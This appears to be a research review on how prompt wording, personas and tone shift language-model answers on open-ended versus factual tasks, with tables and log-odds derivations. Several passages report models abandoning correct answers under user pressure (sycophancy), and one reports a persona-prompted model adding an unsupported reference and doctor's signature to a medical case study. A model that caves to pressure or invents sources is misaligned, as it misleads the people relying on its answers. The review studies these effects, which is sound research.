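Their proposed remedy, PRISM, offers some further evidence that a persona's value depends on the task. PRISM trains a model to reproduce its better persona-prompted answers without the persona, and adds a small switch that determines for each request whether to use the new behaviour. The switch was not given the type of task. For Qwen, it turned the new behaviour on for about 6% of exam questions and 73% to 78% of harmful requests. Across MT-Bench categories, the share ranged from 10% to 100%. Exam accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the MT-Bench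 average rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

### Templates matter for exams, wording for open requests

The kind of rewording also matters. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) compared three small changes to a prompt: spelling errors, a new template (the layout and labels around the question) and a paraphrase. It used 20 versions of each kind for multiple-choice questions from MMLU and for open-ended requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The eight models were small, with about seven or eight billion parameters, and all are now old.

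Their measure doesn't ask whether an answer is right. It checks how much the probability of a reply changes when a different version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it:

sensitivity = average over pairs i, j of | log ( p(yⱼ | xᵢ) / p(yⱼ | xⱼ) ) | / Lⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two versions of the same request, yⱼ is the model's reply to xⱼ, and Lⱼ is the number of tokens in that reply. If the reply is equally likely under both versions, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Dividing by Lⱼ lets researchers compare short and long replies. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, the results were:

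| Change to the prompt | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.087 | 0.184 |
| New template | 1.048 | 0.150 |
| Paraphrase | 0.134 | 0.413 |

A new template had by far the largest effect on multiple-choice questions in all eight models, but paraphrases changed open-ended replies more than multiple-choice ones in seven of the eight. With all three kinds of change mixed together, multiple-choice questions were more sensitive in seven models, the opposite of what we would expect if open-ended tasks were always easier to steer.

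Much of the template effect may be on the form of the answer. Depending on the layout, a model can begin with "B", "(B)" or "The answer is", and each opening is unlikely under a layout that produces a different one. The researchers generated only five tokens for each exam answer and thirty for each open-ended one, so an unusual first token affects the exam scores much more, even after division by length. Adding one worked example, which shows the model what form to use, cut the template sensitivity of Mistral-7B from 1.222 to 0.200. But the sensitivity of the instruction-trained version fell only from 1.464 to 1.387, so form may not be the whole explanation.

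Paraphrasing is closer to what most people mean by changing the wording of a prompt, and the evidence suggests that it does change open-ended answers more. It is harder to know whether the paraphrases, which GPT-3.5 wrote, kept the meaning fixed. Replacing "describe" with "explain" makes no difference to a question about a capital city but could reasonably change an essay.

### Originality and the number of ideas

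In the plastic-bottle experiment by Haase and colleagues, prompts explained 36% of the variation in originality but only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas. The choice of model explained 41% and 51%, respectively.

The originality result comes mostly from prompts that asked for originality. The basic request averaged 3.49 out of 5. Random spelling errors (3.48), a worked example (3.48) and an instruction to think step by step (3.46) made almost no difference. The three most effective prompts called the model the most creative person on the planet (3.89), told it to be bold and weird and to think across fields (3.88), or told it to avoid generic ideas (3.81).

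A paraphrase and a version with the information in a different order had smaller effects, with scores of 3.63 and 3.59. Those versions also contained extra encouragement, such as "inventive, unusual, or imaginative". The scores roughly follow how strongly each prompt encourages unusual ideas. The open-ended task allowed very different answers, but spelling errors did not change what the prompt requested.

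The creative persona also worked much better on some models than on others. Grok 4.1's score rose from 3.52 to 4.39, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose only from 3.39 to 3.51. Haase and colleagues suggest that the persona reveals a hidden creative ability in the more capable models. That doesn't explain why Qwen 3 235B, which is much larger than Llama, gained only 0.11. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) had also found that the choice of prompt affected models differently, in tests of 14 earlier models.

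The 4% figure for the number of ideas is easy to misread, because the persona cut the average from 57.6 ideas to 20.5, a fall of 64%, and the number fell in all 12 models. Haase and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their prompts had little impact on how many ideas a model produces.

Prompts account for a small share of the variance because the total includes large differences between models. GPT 5.2 listed 158 ideas on average and Mistral Nemo listed 11. With a gap that large, even a prompt that removes most of the ideas explains only a small part of the variation. The persona also reduced GPT 5.1's count by about 161 ideas and Gemini 3 Pro's by about three, and the analysis counts such uneven effects as an interaction between prompt and model, not as an effect of the prompt. Analysing the logarithm of the number of ideas, which treats equal percentage changes as equal, would probably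 have given prompts a larger share.

Originality may have risen partly because replies contained fewer ideas. The originality score is an average over all the ideas in a reply, so a model can raise it by stopping before it reaches the routine ones. The persona prompt describes the model as the one people turn to when nobody else can find "a fresh idea", which could easily be read as a request for a short list of good ones. Longer ideas also tended to score higher (correlation 0.35). The ranking of models held after adjusting for length, with Gemini 3 Pro still first, but that doesn't show how much of the persona's effect would remain after the same adjustment.

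A formatting rule can alter content. One of the ten prompts required each idea to be a single sentence with no titles or colons, and 99.99% of the ideas contained no colon. But the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points compared with the basic request, and some common ideas, such as building a miniature greenhouse, appeared in identical words more than 100 times. Many models normally write a short title, a colon and then a description. Without that pattern, they seem to have reused the same stock sentences.

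### Roles in real requests

Ji and colleagues tested real requests with and without a role, which are closer to everyday chatbot use than listing uses for a bottle. To measure expert depth, an LLM judge answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each reply, and the share of passes became a score from 1 to 5. The lists came from the version of the request without a role, so they didn't reward a reply for sounding like a doctor or an analyst. The researchers also added one to three rules to each request, such as a word limit or a forbidden word, and a program checked whether the reply followed them. The arrows show the change when the request included a role.

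| Model | Expert depth (1 to 5) | Replies that followed the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.56 → 3.55 | 76.9 → 52.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.84 → 3.76 | 80.3 → 53.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.93 → 3.91 | 80.3 → 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 84.5 → 55.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 89.4 → 60.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 78.4 → 58.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 → 2.04 | 89.0 → 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 74.9 → 58.0 |

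Adding a role increased depth by close to a full point in the four Qwen models, by about half a point or less in Gemini and GPT-5.4, and by almost nothing in Llama and Claude. Llama and Claude both had room to improve, especially Llama, which scored under 2 without a role. So a role doesn't always make an open-ended answer more expert.

One request was for Python code to detect and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", the model chose a method for handling rare cases and warned that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous for someone with a brain injury. The reply's depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2. The added medical caution is a little strange for a data scientist role. This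 is a single pair of replies, so some of the difference could be chance.

Two checks reduce the average gain in depth without removing it. Replies with a role were longer, and when the researchers compared only Qwen replies of similar length, the gain fell from 0.97 to 0.46. They also had four judges score the same 200 pairs of replies from the largest Qwen model. The gain was 0.28 to 0.37 with three of the judges, but only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. All four judges rated replies with a role about half a point or more higher on whether they carried out the task completely, such as by including every necessary step of a procedure.

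The extra detail sometimes had no basis. A model without a role refused to write a medical case study of a named patient, partly because the request called for references to images that did not exist. When given the role of "medical researcher", it wrote the case study and later added an academic reference and a doctor's signature that nothing in the conversation supported. On average, however, roles had little effect on the amount of unsupported detail. The small increase among the Qwen models disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length, which suggests that longer replies had more room for such details.

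### When a checkable rule breaks

The fall of 17 to 30 points in rule-following happened in every model and is larger than nearly all the effects of roles on exam accuracy. A program can check these rules by counting words or looking for a comma, so no LLM judge was involved. The result doesn't fit a simple rule that answers are stable if they can be checked and unstable otherwise.

The likely reason is that a request can have many acceptable answers even when each answer is checkable. The question of who wrote Hamlet has one acceptable answer, which can be checked. If a prompt asks for a guide to treating heart failure without commas, a program can check for commas, but countless different guides would pass. A role can change which guide the model writes, and many of the alternatives contain commas. The answer to a multiple-choice exam question is a single letter, so the role has no comparable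 choice of content to change.

In one example, a user asked for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that would find mentions of a thirteenth month's salary in German, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model replied with only the pattern, which contained no commas. In the role of an analyst, it also introduced the pattern, explained its parts and added a note on how to use it, and this extra prose contained four commas. The note described the pattern as comma-free, as the user had asked, so the model appears to have applied the rule to the code but not to the explanation.

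Reply length explained almost none of the average fall in rule-following when a role was added, even though every additional sentence is another chance to break a rule against commas. Ji and colleagues estimated an odds ratio, here the odds of following a rule with a role divided by the odds without one. It was 0.124 before they accounted for reply length and 0.127 afterwards.

The kind of rule made more difference. Compliance fell most for rules about the body of the text, such as required keywords, forbidden words and word counts. It also fell sharply for a fixed closing phrase, which the model has to remember after writing everything else. It fell less for rules about the outer structure, such as having a title or labelled sections. Ji and colleagues think the explanations and details that suit a role compete with rules about content. This is plausible, because banning an ordinary word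 might make it harder to sound like an expert, while requiring a title wouldn't.

The bottle experiment, in which models almost always obeyed the ban on colons, is consistent with this. Its prompt had no role and asked for short one-line ideas, so the rule had little to conflict with. The result shows that models can follow a checkable rule on a very open task. A second instruction that calls for a different kind of reply seems to cause the trouble.

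The models that followed rules best without a role tended to lose the most when given one. Adding a role lowered every model's score, moving the range from 74.9%–89.4% down to 52.4%–60.1%. A company that chose Gemini or Llama for its reliability with formats would lose much of that advantage by adding a role to the prompt.

### Asking for more variety

Even when a prompt directly asks for a property, open-ended answers can fall well short of it for some properties. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) asked seven models from different companies, and 102 people, for creative uses of five objects: a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers. They converted each set of answers into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between the lists from different models or different people. A distance near 0 means that two respondents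 gave much the same ideas, and a larger distance means that their ideas had less in common.

With the ordinary system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant"), the average distance between models was 0.459, compared with 0.738 between people. The researchers then tried three other system prompts.

| System prompt | Originality of the answers | Variety across models |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 0.711 | 0.459 |
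| Creative | 0.733 | 0.503 |
| Very creative | 0.754 | 0.576 |
| Unoriginal and bland | 0.702 | 0.492 |
| (People) | 0.695 | 0.738 |

The "very creative" prompt told the models that they were about to take a creativity test and promised $200 for the highest score. Wenger and Kenett call the resulting increase in variety slight. That description fits the milder creative prompt, which closed 16% of the gap between models and people, but the stronger one closed 42%. Even with the stronger prompt, the models' answers were still much more alike than people's.

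Originality here is the distance between a use and the object, and the models already scored slightly higher on it than people did. Variety depends on whether different models suggest different uses. If a request for creativity leads all seven to the same clever idea about a fork, originality rises but variety does not. Jiang and colleagues found the same kind of agreement in the metaphors about time they collected.

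The prompt that asked for bland, soulless answers lowered originality by only 0.009, although the models could presumably have listed much duller uses for a hammer. It also raised variety from 0.459 to 0.492, three quarters of the increase from the milder creative prompt. Perhaps any unusual system prompt changes the models' standard answers a little, in which case some of the apparent effect of asking for creativity comes from the prompt being unusual. The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, are several generations old, and newer ones may respond more strongly to the same requests.

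## Why would a task with many acceptable answers be easier to steer?

The main explanation is that a prompt most easily moves a model between replies it was already fairly likely to give. An opinion question often leaves the probability spread over several verdicts, so a small push from the wording can change which one the model gives. With a well-known fact, nearly all the probability is already on one answer. This explanation can be stated precisely in mathematical terms, but it assumes that a given wording pushes equally hard on every task, which the evidence supports only in part. Two rival explanations are based on the model's training and on how far a situation dictates behaviour.

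### A fixed push on two answers

Suppose a model can answer a question in only two ways, A or B, and gives A with probability p. The log-odds of A are:

log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

With the natural logarithm, a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 99% has 4.6 and 1% has −4.6. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they can rise by 1 even when the probability is 99% and can't rise by two percentage points.

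A framing can be modeled as a fixed shift in log-odds. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.718. An answer at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 2.718 to 1, so its probability rises to 2.718/3.718, or 73%. An answer at 99% has odds of 99 to 1, which become 269 to 1, so its probability rises only to 99.6%. The table also shows a much larger shift.

| Starting probability | After a shift of +1 | After a shift of +5 |
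|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 94.3% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

A small shift λ in an answer's log-odds changes its probability p by about λ × p × (1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, the same small shift changes a 50% probability about 25 times as much as a 99% probability. Even a shift of −1 lowers 99% only to 97.3%.

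These probabilities are for a single question, and you can't work them out from a benchmark score. A model that scores 80% might have an 80% chance of getting each question right, in which case a shift of −1 would lower its score to about 60%. Or it might always get the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong, in which case the shift would change almost nothing. The small effects of roles and tone on exam scores fit the second case, though they would also fit the first if the shift were very small.

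### From two answers to many

Most requests have far more than two possible replies. Let p(y) be the probability of a reply y under the original prompt. Let f(y) be a number that measures the property the prompt steers, such as how strongly the reply favours remote work. If the prompt reweights replies according to f, the new probability q(y) is:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(λ f(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) × exp(λ f(y))

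Here λ is the strength of the push, Σ means a sum over all possible replies, and dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. It shifts probability from replies with a low f to replies with a high f, but the ratio between the probabilities of two replies with the same f stays the same.

The new average of f, written m, is the sum of q(y) × f(y). Differentiating exp(λf) with respect to λ brings down a factor of f, so m equals Z′/Z, where Z′ is the rate at which Z changes with λ. Differentiating again gives:

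dm/dλ = Z″/Z − (Z′/Z)² = (average of f²) − (average of f)² = variance of f

So as the push gets stronger, the average of f changes at a rate equal to the variance of f at that point. In the two-answer case, f is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the variance is p(1 − p), as before.

For example, a reply about remote work could score +1 if it favours remote work, −1 if it favours the office and 0 if it declines to choose. If a model gives those replies 20%, 20% and 60% of the time, the variance of the score is 0.4, and a push of λ = 0.5 should raise the average score by about 0.2. The exact increase is 0.198, with 31% of replies now favouring remote work and 11.5% the office. If the model declined to choose 98% of the time, the same push would raise the average by only about 0.01.

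### Which properties move, and when

A small change in prompt wording can't shift a property of the answer that doesn't already vary. Replies to "Who wrote Hamlet?" vary in length but almost always give the same name, so a prompt can easily shorten them without changing the name.

The prompt also has to address the property being measured. By the same calculation, any other property g changes at a rate equal to the covariance of f and g, which is zero if the two are unrelated. A push towards originality will therefore change the number of ideas only if original replies tend to contain more or fewer ideas than others. This may be why the creative persona produced fewer plastic-bottle ideas but more original ones.

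A large enough shift can overturn even a confident default. A shift of +5 in log-odds takes an answer from 1% to 60%, because 1% is only 4.6 below an even chance. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that abandon a correct answer under pressure from the user. An answer flips only when the pressure exceeds the model's initial preference for the truth, so the flip rate depends on both how strong that preference was and how far the pressure moved it. Two tasks with the same number of flips could differ in both.

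A prompt can make a rare behaviour much more common while changing its rate by only a fraction of a percentage point. A shift of +1 in log-odds takes a behaviour from 0.1% to about 0.27%, so in a million conversations it would occur about 2,700 times instead of 1,000. A test with 500 replies per prompt would probably find no effect, because the behaviour would appear on average about once with the prompt and less than once without it.

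### If a prompt changes the whole distribution by a fixed amount

An equal push isn't the only possible assumption. Perhaps a given framing changes the whole output distribution by the same amount on every task. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of that amount:

KL = Σ q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For a small tilt, it is about λ²σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of f, and the average of f moves by about λσ². If the divergence has a fixed value κ, then λ must be √(2κ)/σ, and so:

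shift in the average of f ≈ √(2κ) × σ

Dividing the shift in the average by σ leaves √(2κ), which is the same for every task. With κ = 0.02, the average moves by about 0.2 standard deviations whether the task is open-ended or factual. The shift in percentage points still differs. An answer at 50% has a standard deviation of 0.5 and would move by about 10 points, while one at 90% has a standard deviation of 0.3 and would move by about 6. Under an equal small push, the ratio between the two shifts would be larger, at 25 to 9. A tilt moves the average of f further than any other change with the same divergence, so √(2κ) is a limit on small changes as well as an estimate.

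The two assumptions therefore imply different patterns in Cohen's d, which is an effect divided by a standard deviation. An equal push gives a larger d on tasks with more varied replies, while a fixed divergence gives the same d on every task. The demand for a straight answer had a larger d on subjective questions than on objective ones, which seems to support the equal-push assumption. But those standard deviations mostly reflect differences between questions, whereas the formulas require the spread of repeated replies to the same question. The demand was also far too strong for a small-push approximation to hold.

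### Do pushes add up?

The equal push is a modeling assumption, not a finding. If λ could differ for every question, a tilt could fit any change in a two-answer task, so the model makes a testable prediction only when λ stays the same across cases. A weaker requirement is that separate influences add in log-odds.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant's yes-or-no answers matched a persona it would normally reject, such as a narcissist, and then asked a new question. They also steered the model directly by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, a method called activation steering. Their equation treats examples as evidence:

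log-odds of matching the persona = b + γN^(1 − α) + a × m

Here b is the model's default, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The constants γ and a set how much the examples and the steering contribute, and α makes each further example count for less. Predictions for held-out steering strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

The equation explains why adding examples to a prompt can seem to do nothing and then suddenly work. If a behaviour occurs 1% of the time by default, examples that add 2 units of log-odds raise it to only about 7%. Adding 4.6 units raises it to 50%, and 7 units to 92%. The log-odds grow gradually, but the probability changes fastest near 50%. The equation, including γ and a, was fitted to average behaviour on questions with two sides, so the fit shows that influences on one behaviour add up, but not that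 an influence is equally strong on different behaviours.

The effects of much weaker cues also roughly add up. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) varied details irrelevant to the question, such as the phrasing of an unrelated story, before asking 16 models for a preference or a moral judgement. Adding the separate effects explained a median of about 75% of the variation in log-odds on new prompts. Combining many cues that pointed the same way often reversed an answer. However, an answer whose probability started near 0% or 100% could move a long way in log-odds without reversing, as the table of fixed pushes suggests.

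### Is the push the same size everywhere?

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of an equal push. They added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to exam questions, sometimes replacing the professor with a friend or a dog. For each of three small models, they chose 800 pairs of a question and a suggested option, so that the model's initial chance of picking that option ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. The model reasoned before answering, and they sampled 200 or 500 replies to each version of each question.

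On average, the shift in log-odds hardly depended on the starting probability between 10% and 90%. The fitted slopes between the log-odds before and after a hint were all between 0.9 and 1.1, where a slope of 1 would mean a perfectly constant shift. The probabilities of the other options also kept roughly the same ratios to each other, as they would under a tilt. In two of the models, even the dog's hint shifted the log-odds by at least 2 on average, enough to take an option from 50% to 88%.

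The average push was the same across levels of confidence, but it differed greatly between individual questions. The correlation between the effects of the dog's and the friend's hints ranged from 0.78 to 0.89, so some questions were easy to influence whoever gave the hint. If open-ended questions tend to be easier to influence, prompts would push harder on them as well as having more room to change the answer. Guo and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and models with two to four billion parameters, so their results can't show whether this is true. A hint also specifies an answer, whereas a rude or cheerful tone doesn't obviously favour any option on an exam.

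The size of the shift doesn't match a reasonable response to evidence. A hint from a source that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions is no better than a guess, so Bayes' rule gives a shift of zero. Both models in this part of the study still moved towards the suggested option. Raising the source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% increased the shift by 1.46 in one model and 0.40 in the other, compared with 5.89 under Bayes' rule.

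Training could produce a constant push of this kind. Developers often reward a model for preferred replies while penalising its KL divergence from an earlier version of itself. With a reward R for following a hint and a penalty weight β, the optimal policy adds exactly R/β to the log-odds of the hinted answer, whatever the question. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model this way on invented questions, with R = 1 and β = 0.6, and it learned to follow even a source that gave no information. They don't claim that the larger models acquired the habit this way.

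*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a less tidy picture. In nine models, evidence for another answer did more than add to the log-odds. It also weakened the preference the model already had:

new preference = w × old preference + push

An equal push requires w to be 1, but it was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to a wrong one by 4.6 units, which means it picks the right one of the two 99% of the time. Because w multiplies this preference, a w of 0.5 reduces it to 2.3 units, and a push of 2.3 then makes the two answers equally likely. Confident answers would therefore be much easier to overturn than the simple model implies. Some of the push also went to other wrong answers, which wouldn't happen if it favoured only a single answer. The slopes near 1 for exam hints, however, are consistent with an equal push. The difference may be because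 the evidence messages were far stronger, with pushes of 7 to 36 units on the suggested answer.

Activation steering gives another reason to doubt that the same intervention affects every property equally. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured how much the log-odds of a target answer rose with each unit of steering, using 38 sets of questions about personas, truthfulness and safety. The rise was larger where the model's internal states for the two kinds of answer were far apart compared with the scatter within each kind (correlation 0.76). Prompts may not work in the same way as steering, but assigning a role could similarly have a larger effect on a trait that the model represents clearly.

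### What happens inside the model

Rewording a prompt changes its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, to connect that change with the output:

Δ log π ≈ ∇ log π · Δh, and so |Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ × ‖Δh‖

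Here π is the probability of a particular next token, such as the letter of the right answer, and Δh is the difference between the hidden states of the two prompts. The gradient ∇ log π gives the rate at which log π changes with each number in the hidden state, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The right-hand side is the most that log π can change under the approximation.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of distance and gradient still rose. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at one layer, sensitivity fell, so the distance was at least part of the cause. However, the product is only an upper limit, so a high value doesn't guarantee a large change. A distance of 70 may also be too large for a straight-line approximation,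 and the models were small, with at most four billion parameters.

This analysis gives the same room to move as the simple model. In a two-answer question, log p changes with the log-odds at a rate of 1 − p, so p changes at a rate of p(1 − p), the same product as before. But the analysis gives no reason to expect an equal push on every question, because the gradient and the distance can both vary.

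Liu and Chu also found that in most of their models, the prompt template explained more of the variation in a token's logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) than the question did. Some of that variation may have no effect on the answer, because adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a template has the same large effect on the answer to every question.

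Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, found better evidence for a shared push. They replaced one instruction with another, such as asking for a text's emotion instead of its topic, and compared the hidden states for many texts. Adding the same list of numbers to every hidden state explained the largest share of the change. If that happened just before the output, it would change the log-odds between any two given tokens by the same amount for every text. But the shared push only partly reproduced the new instruction's effect on behaviour. Reproducing more of the effect required a transformation that acted differently on different texts. These instructions also changed the task, so a change of tone might work differently.

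### When the model learned the behaviour

Hu and colleagues attribute the different effects of expert personas to the stage of training in which the model learned each ability. A persona is an instruction, so it should strengthen what the model learned in instruction tuning, such as matching a tone, using a format and refusing harmful tasks. They suggest that it also puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts learned in pretraining.

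This account predicts the direction of the effect as well as its size. Longer personas should lower factual accuracy while improving tone and format, whereas a tilt could favour right or wrong answers. The account also predicts that a persona can't strengthen a behaviour that later training has erased. The best evidence for this comes from the two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Every persona, whatever its field, raised their scores on reasoning, coding and science, the subjects that dominated the training data. Scores on writing, roleplay and humanities fell. An expert persona matched to the task did little or no better than a random one, so the extra text may have mattered more than the role it described.

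The account also implies that personas should have larger effects on models with more training in following system prompts. Hu and colleagues report this pattern, but the evidence is weak. They rank Llama-3.1-8B as the most heavily optimised, and its very large drop on exam questions may be a scoring failure. Its refusals rose by fewer percentage points than Qwen2.5-7B's, but the two increases are almost the same in log-odds (0.56 and 0.60), which looks more like an equal effect on models with different initial refusal rates. Mistral's refusals didn't change, though, so the effect was not equal across all the models.

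Instruction tuning can also make a model's factual answers harder to change. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* finds that, across 56 models, instruction tuning mainly strengthened the initial preference for the truth. Large tuned models usually resisted pressure better than untuned ones, though small tuned models could become less robust. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that instruction tuning simply leaves factual recall exposed to prompts, although social pressure and expert personas may affect models differently.

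### Situations that leave room for personality

Psychologists have a similar idea about people, called situational strength. Personality shows most in weak situations, which leave people free to choose how to behave, and least in strong ones. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but people spend a free afternoon in very different ways. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) reports that the kind of situation also affects how a trait shows, so an extravert may be especially sociable among friends but assertive or even aggressive in a negotiation. By analogy, a persona should have little effect on a question with a fixed answer and more on a request that leaves the choice open.

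*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this in a simulated hospital department of seven AI agents. The agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck, and the agent acting as chair decided what to do. The medical evidence stayed fixed, while the prompts for the chair and its deputy changed. The figures show how often the chair chose to operate immediately.

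| Type of case | No persona | Autocratic chair | Avoidant chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, or patient had no operation (6 cases) | 56% | 100% | 6% |
| Difficult diagnosis (8 cases) | 50% | 88% | 0% |
| Clear need for surgery (6 cases) | 67% | 94% | 0% |

The autocratic persona had its largest effect on the borderline cases, as situational strength predicts. But the avoidant persona had its largest effect, a fall of 67 points, where the need for surgery was clearest. Both results may come from the limits of the scale, since the rate for borderline cases rose as far as it could and the rate for clear cases had the furthest to fall. There were few cases, and researchers rather than clinicians had grouped them, so the test can't show whether an effect was larger because the situation was weak or because the starting rate left more room for change.

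The type of decision gives somewhat better support. Without a persona, the chair planned surgery in every run but chose to operate immediately in only 57%. The autocratic persona raised that to 93% and the avoidant one cut it to 2%, but under either persona, surgery remained part of the plan in at least 88% of runs. The evidence left more doubt about when to operate than about whether to, and the personas mostly affected the timing. But the prompts also addressed timing directly, telling the autocratic chair to rule quickly and the avoidant chair to seek more evidence. When Bai and colleagues described only the chairs' personalities, the effects on immediate surgery were 57% and 76% as large as before.

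### Where the explanations disagree

Open-ended tasks usually have varied replies, depend on skills from instruction tuning, and leave the choice open, so all three explanations predict the same broad pattern. Their predictions differ when those features don't occur together. In the table, "spread" is how varied a model's replies are before the intervention, and the first column of predictions assumes an equal push.

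| Case | Room to move | Stage of training | Situational strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure fact and an opinion, with the same spread | Equal changes | Opinion shifts more in style or stance, while accuracy on the fact falls | Opinion changes more |
| The same request before and after instruction tuning, with the same spread | Equal changes | Larger change after tuning | Equal changes |
| An open request that the model nearly always answers in the same way | Little change unless the push is strong | Large change only if instruction tuning taught the relevant behaviour | Large change |

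Models can give a habitual answer even when a request is open. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, they mostly chose a river. If steering depends on how many answers the task allows, a mild request for a bolder metaphor should be enough to replace the river. If it depends on how much the models' answers already vary, only a strong request should replace it.

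## Does the kind of task matter, or the model's uncertainty?

The model's uncertainty explains a good part of why prompt wording changes open-ended answers more than factual ones, but not all of it. Prompts change a model's answers to hard factual questions more often than to easy ones, and models often answer a vague or debatable question the same way every time. But a strong prompt can overturn an answer that the model otherwise never varies, and some answers are easier to change than others, even when the model starts out equally confident in them.

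"Factual" and "open-ended" may just be rough labels for how settled the model's answer already is. Well-known facts usually have settled answers and many opinions don't, so task type and uncertainty mostly predict the same sensitivity to wording. Their predictions differ when a model has to guess a fact, such as an obscure sports result, or always gives the same opinion. If only uncertainty matters, as the calculation with a fixed push assumes, the guess should be easy to sway and the opinion hard.

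### Judgements a model always makes the same way

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports the most direct test. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, judging whether a piece of code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. Each model judged each item by itself ten times, then again at the end of a conversation containing 5 to 50 earlier judgements, which were mostly "no", mostly "yes" or evenly divided. The earlier judgements were about other items, so they gave the model no facts about the one it was judging.

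The ten solo answers show how settled the model was. If p is the share of "yes" answers, their entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and 1 when they split five to five. A split of eight to two gives 0.72, which Temkit used as the cutoff between low and high uncertainty.

| Answers without a conversation | Average shift (percentage points) | Cohen's d |
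|---|---|---|
| All the same (H = 0) | 4.1 | 0.15 |
| Low uncertainty (H up to 0.72) | 9.2 | 0.21 |
| High uncertainty (H above 0.72) | 13.5 | 0.36 |

The published values of d range from −0.15 to −0.36, but the table gives only their absolute values because the paper's formula and text are inconsistent about which direction a negative value indicates. In percentage points, the conversation moved the most uncertain judgements roughly three times as far as the settled ones.

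Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty and the size of the shift in either direction, but chance inflates that figure. A model that says "yes" half the time will often give four yeses in one set of ten and six in the next, even if nothing has changed, while a model that always says "yes" will give ten both times. The averages in the table are more reliable because chance differences in opposite directions cancel.

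Temkit labelled a third of the items as ambiguous, meaning that either answer was defensible. In 79% of the results for those items, the model gave the same answer every time it judged the item alone. The model can therefore have a settled answer to a question that people find debatable. Without such cases, the uncertainty explanation would be no different from the task explanation.

Temkit goes further and concludes that the ambiguous label adds little once we know the model's own uncertainty. The published averages don't seem to support this. Suppose the size of the shift depended only on which of the three uncertainty groups a result belonged to. We could then predict the average shift for each label from the number of its results in each group:

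| Temkit's label | Results with a settled model | Predicted shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79% | 5.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Clearly good | 86% | 5.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Clearly bad | 98% | 4.2 points | 0.4 points, the other way |

Ambiguous items moved about twice as far as expected from the model's measured uncertainty, and clearly bad ones hardly moved. The comparison is approximate because the uncertainty groups leave out items with too few readable solo answers.

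Ten identical answers may be too coarse a measure of uncertainty. A model with a 97% chance of saying "no" will do so ten times out of ten about 74% of the time, so it often looks just as certain as a model with a 99.999% chance. A shift of 3 log-odds units towards "yes" would lower the first model's chance of saying "no" to 62% but leave the second's above 99.9%. Temkit's ambiguous items may have been closer to the boundary between "yes" and "no" than the solo answers could show. If so, uncertainty still explains the result, but the experiment can't distinguish this from an effect of ambiguity itself.

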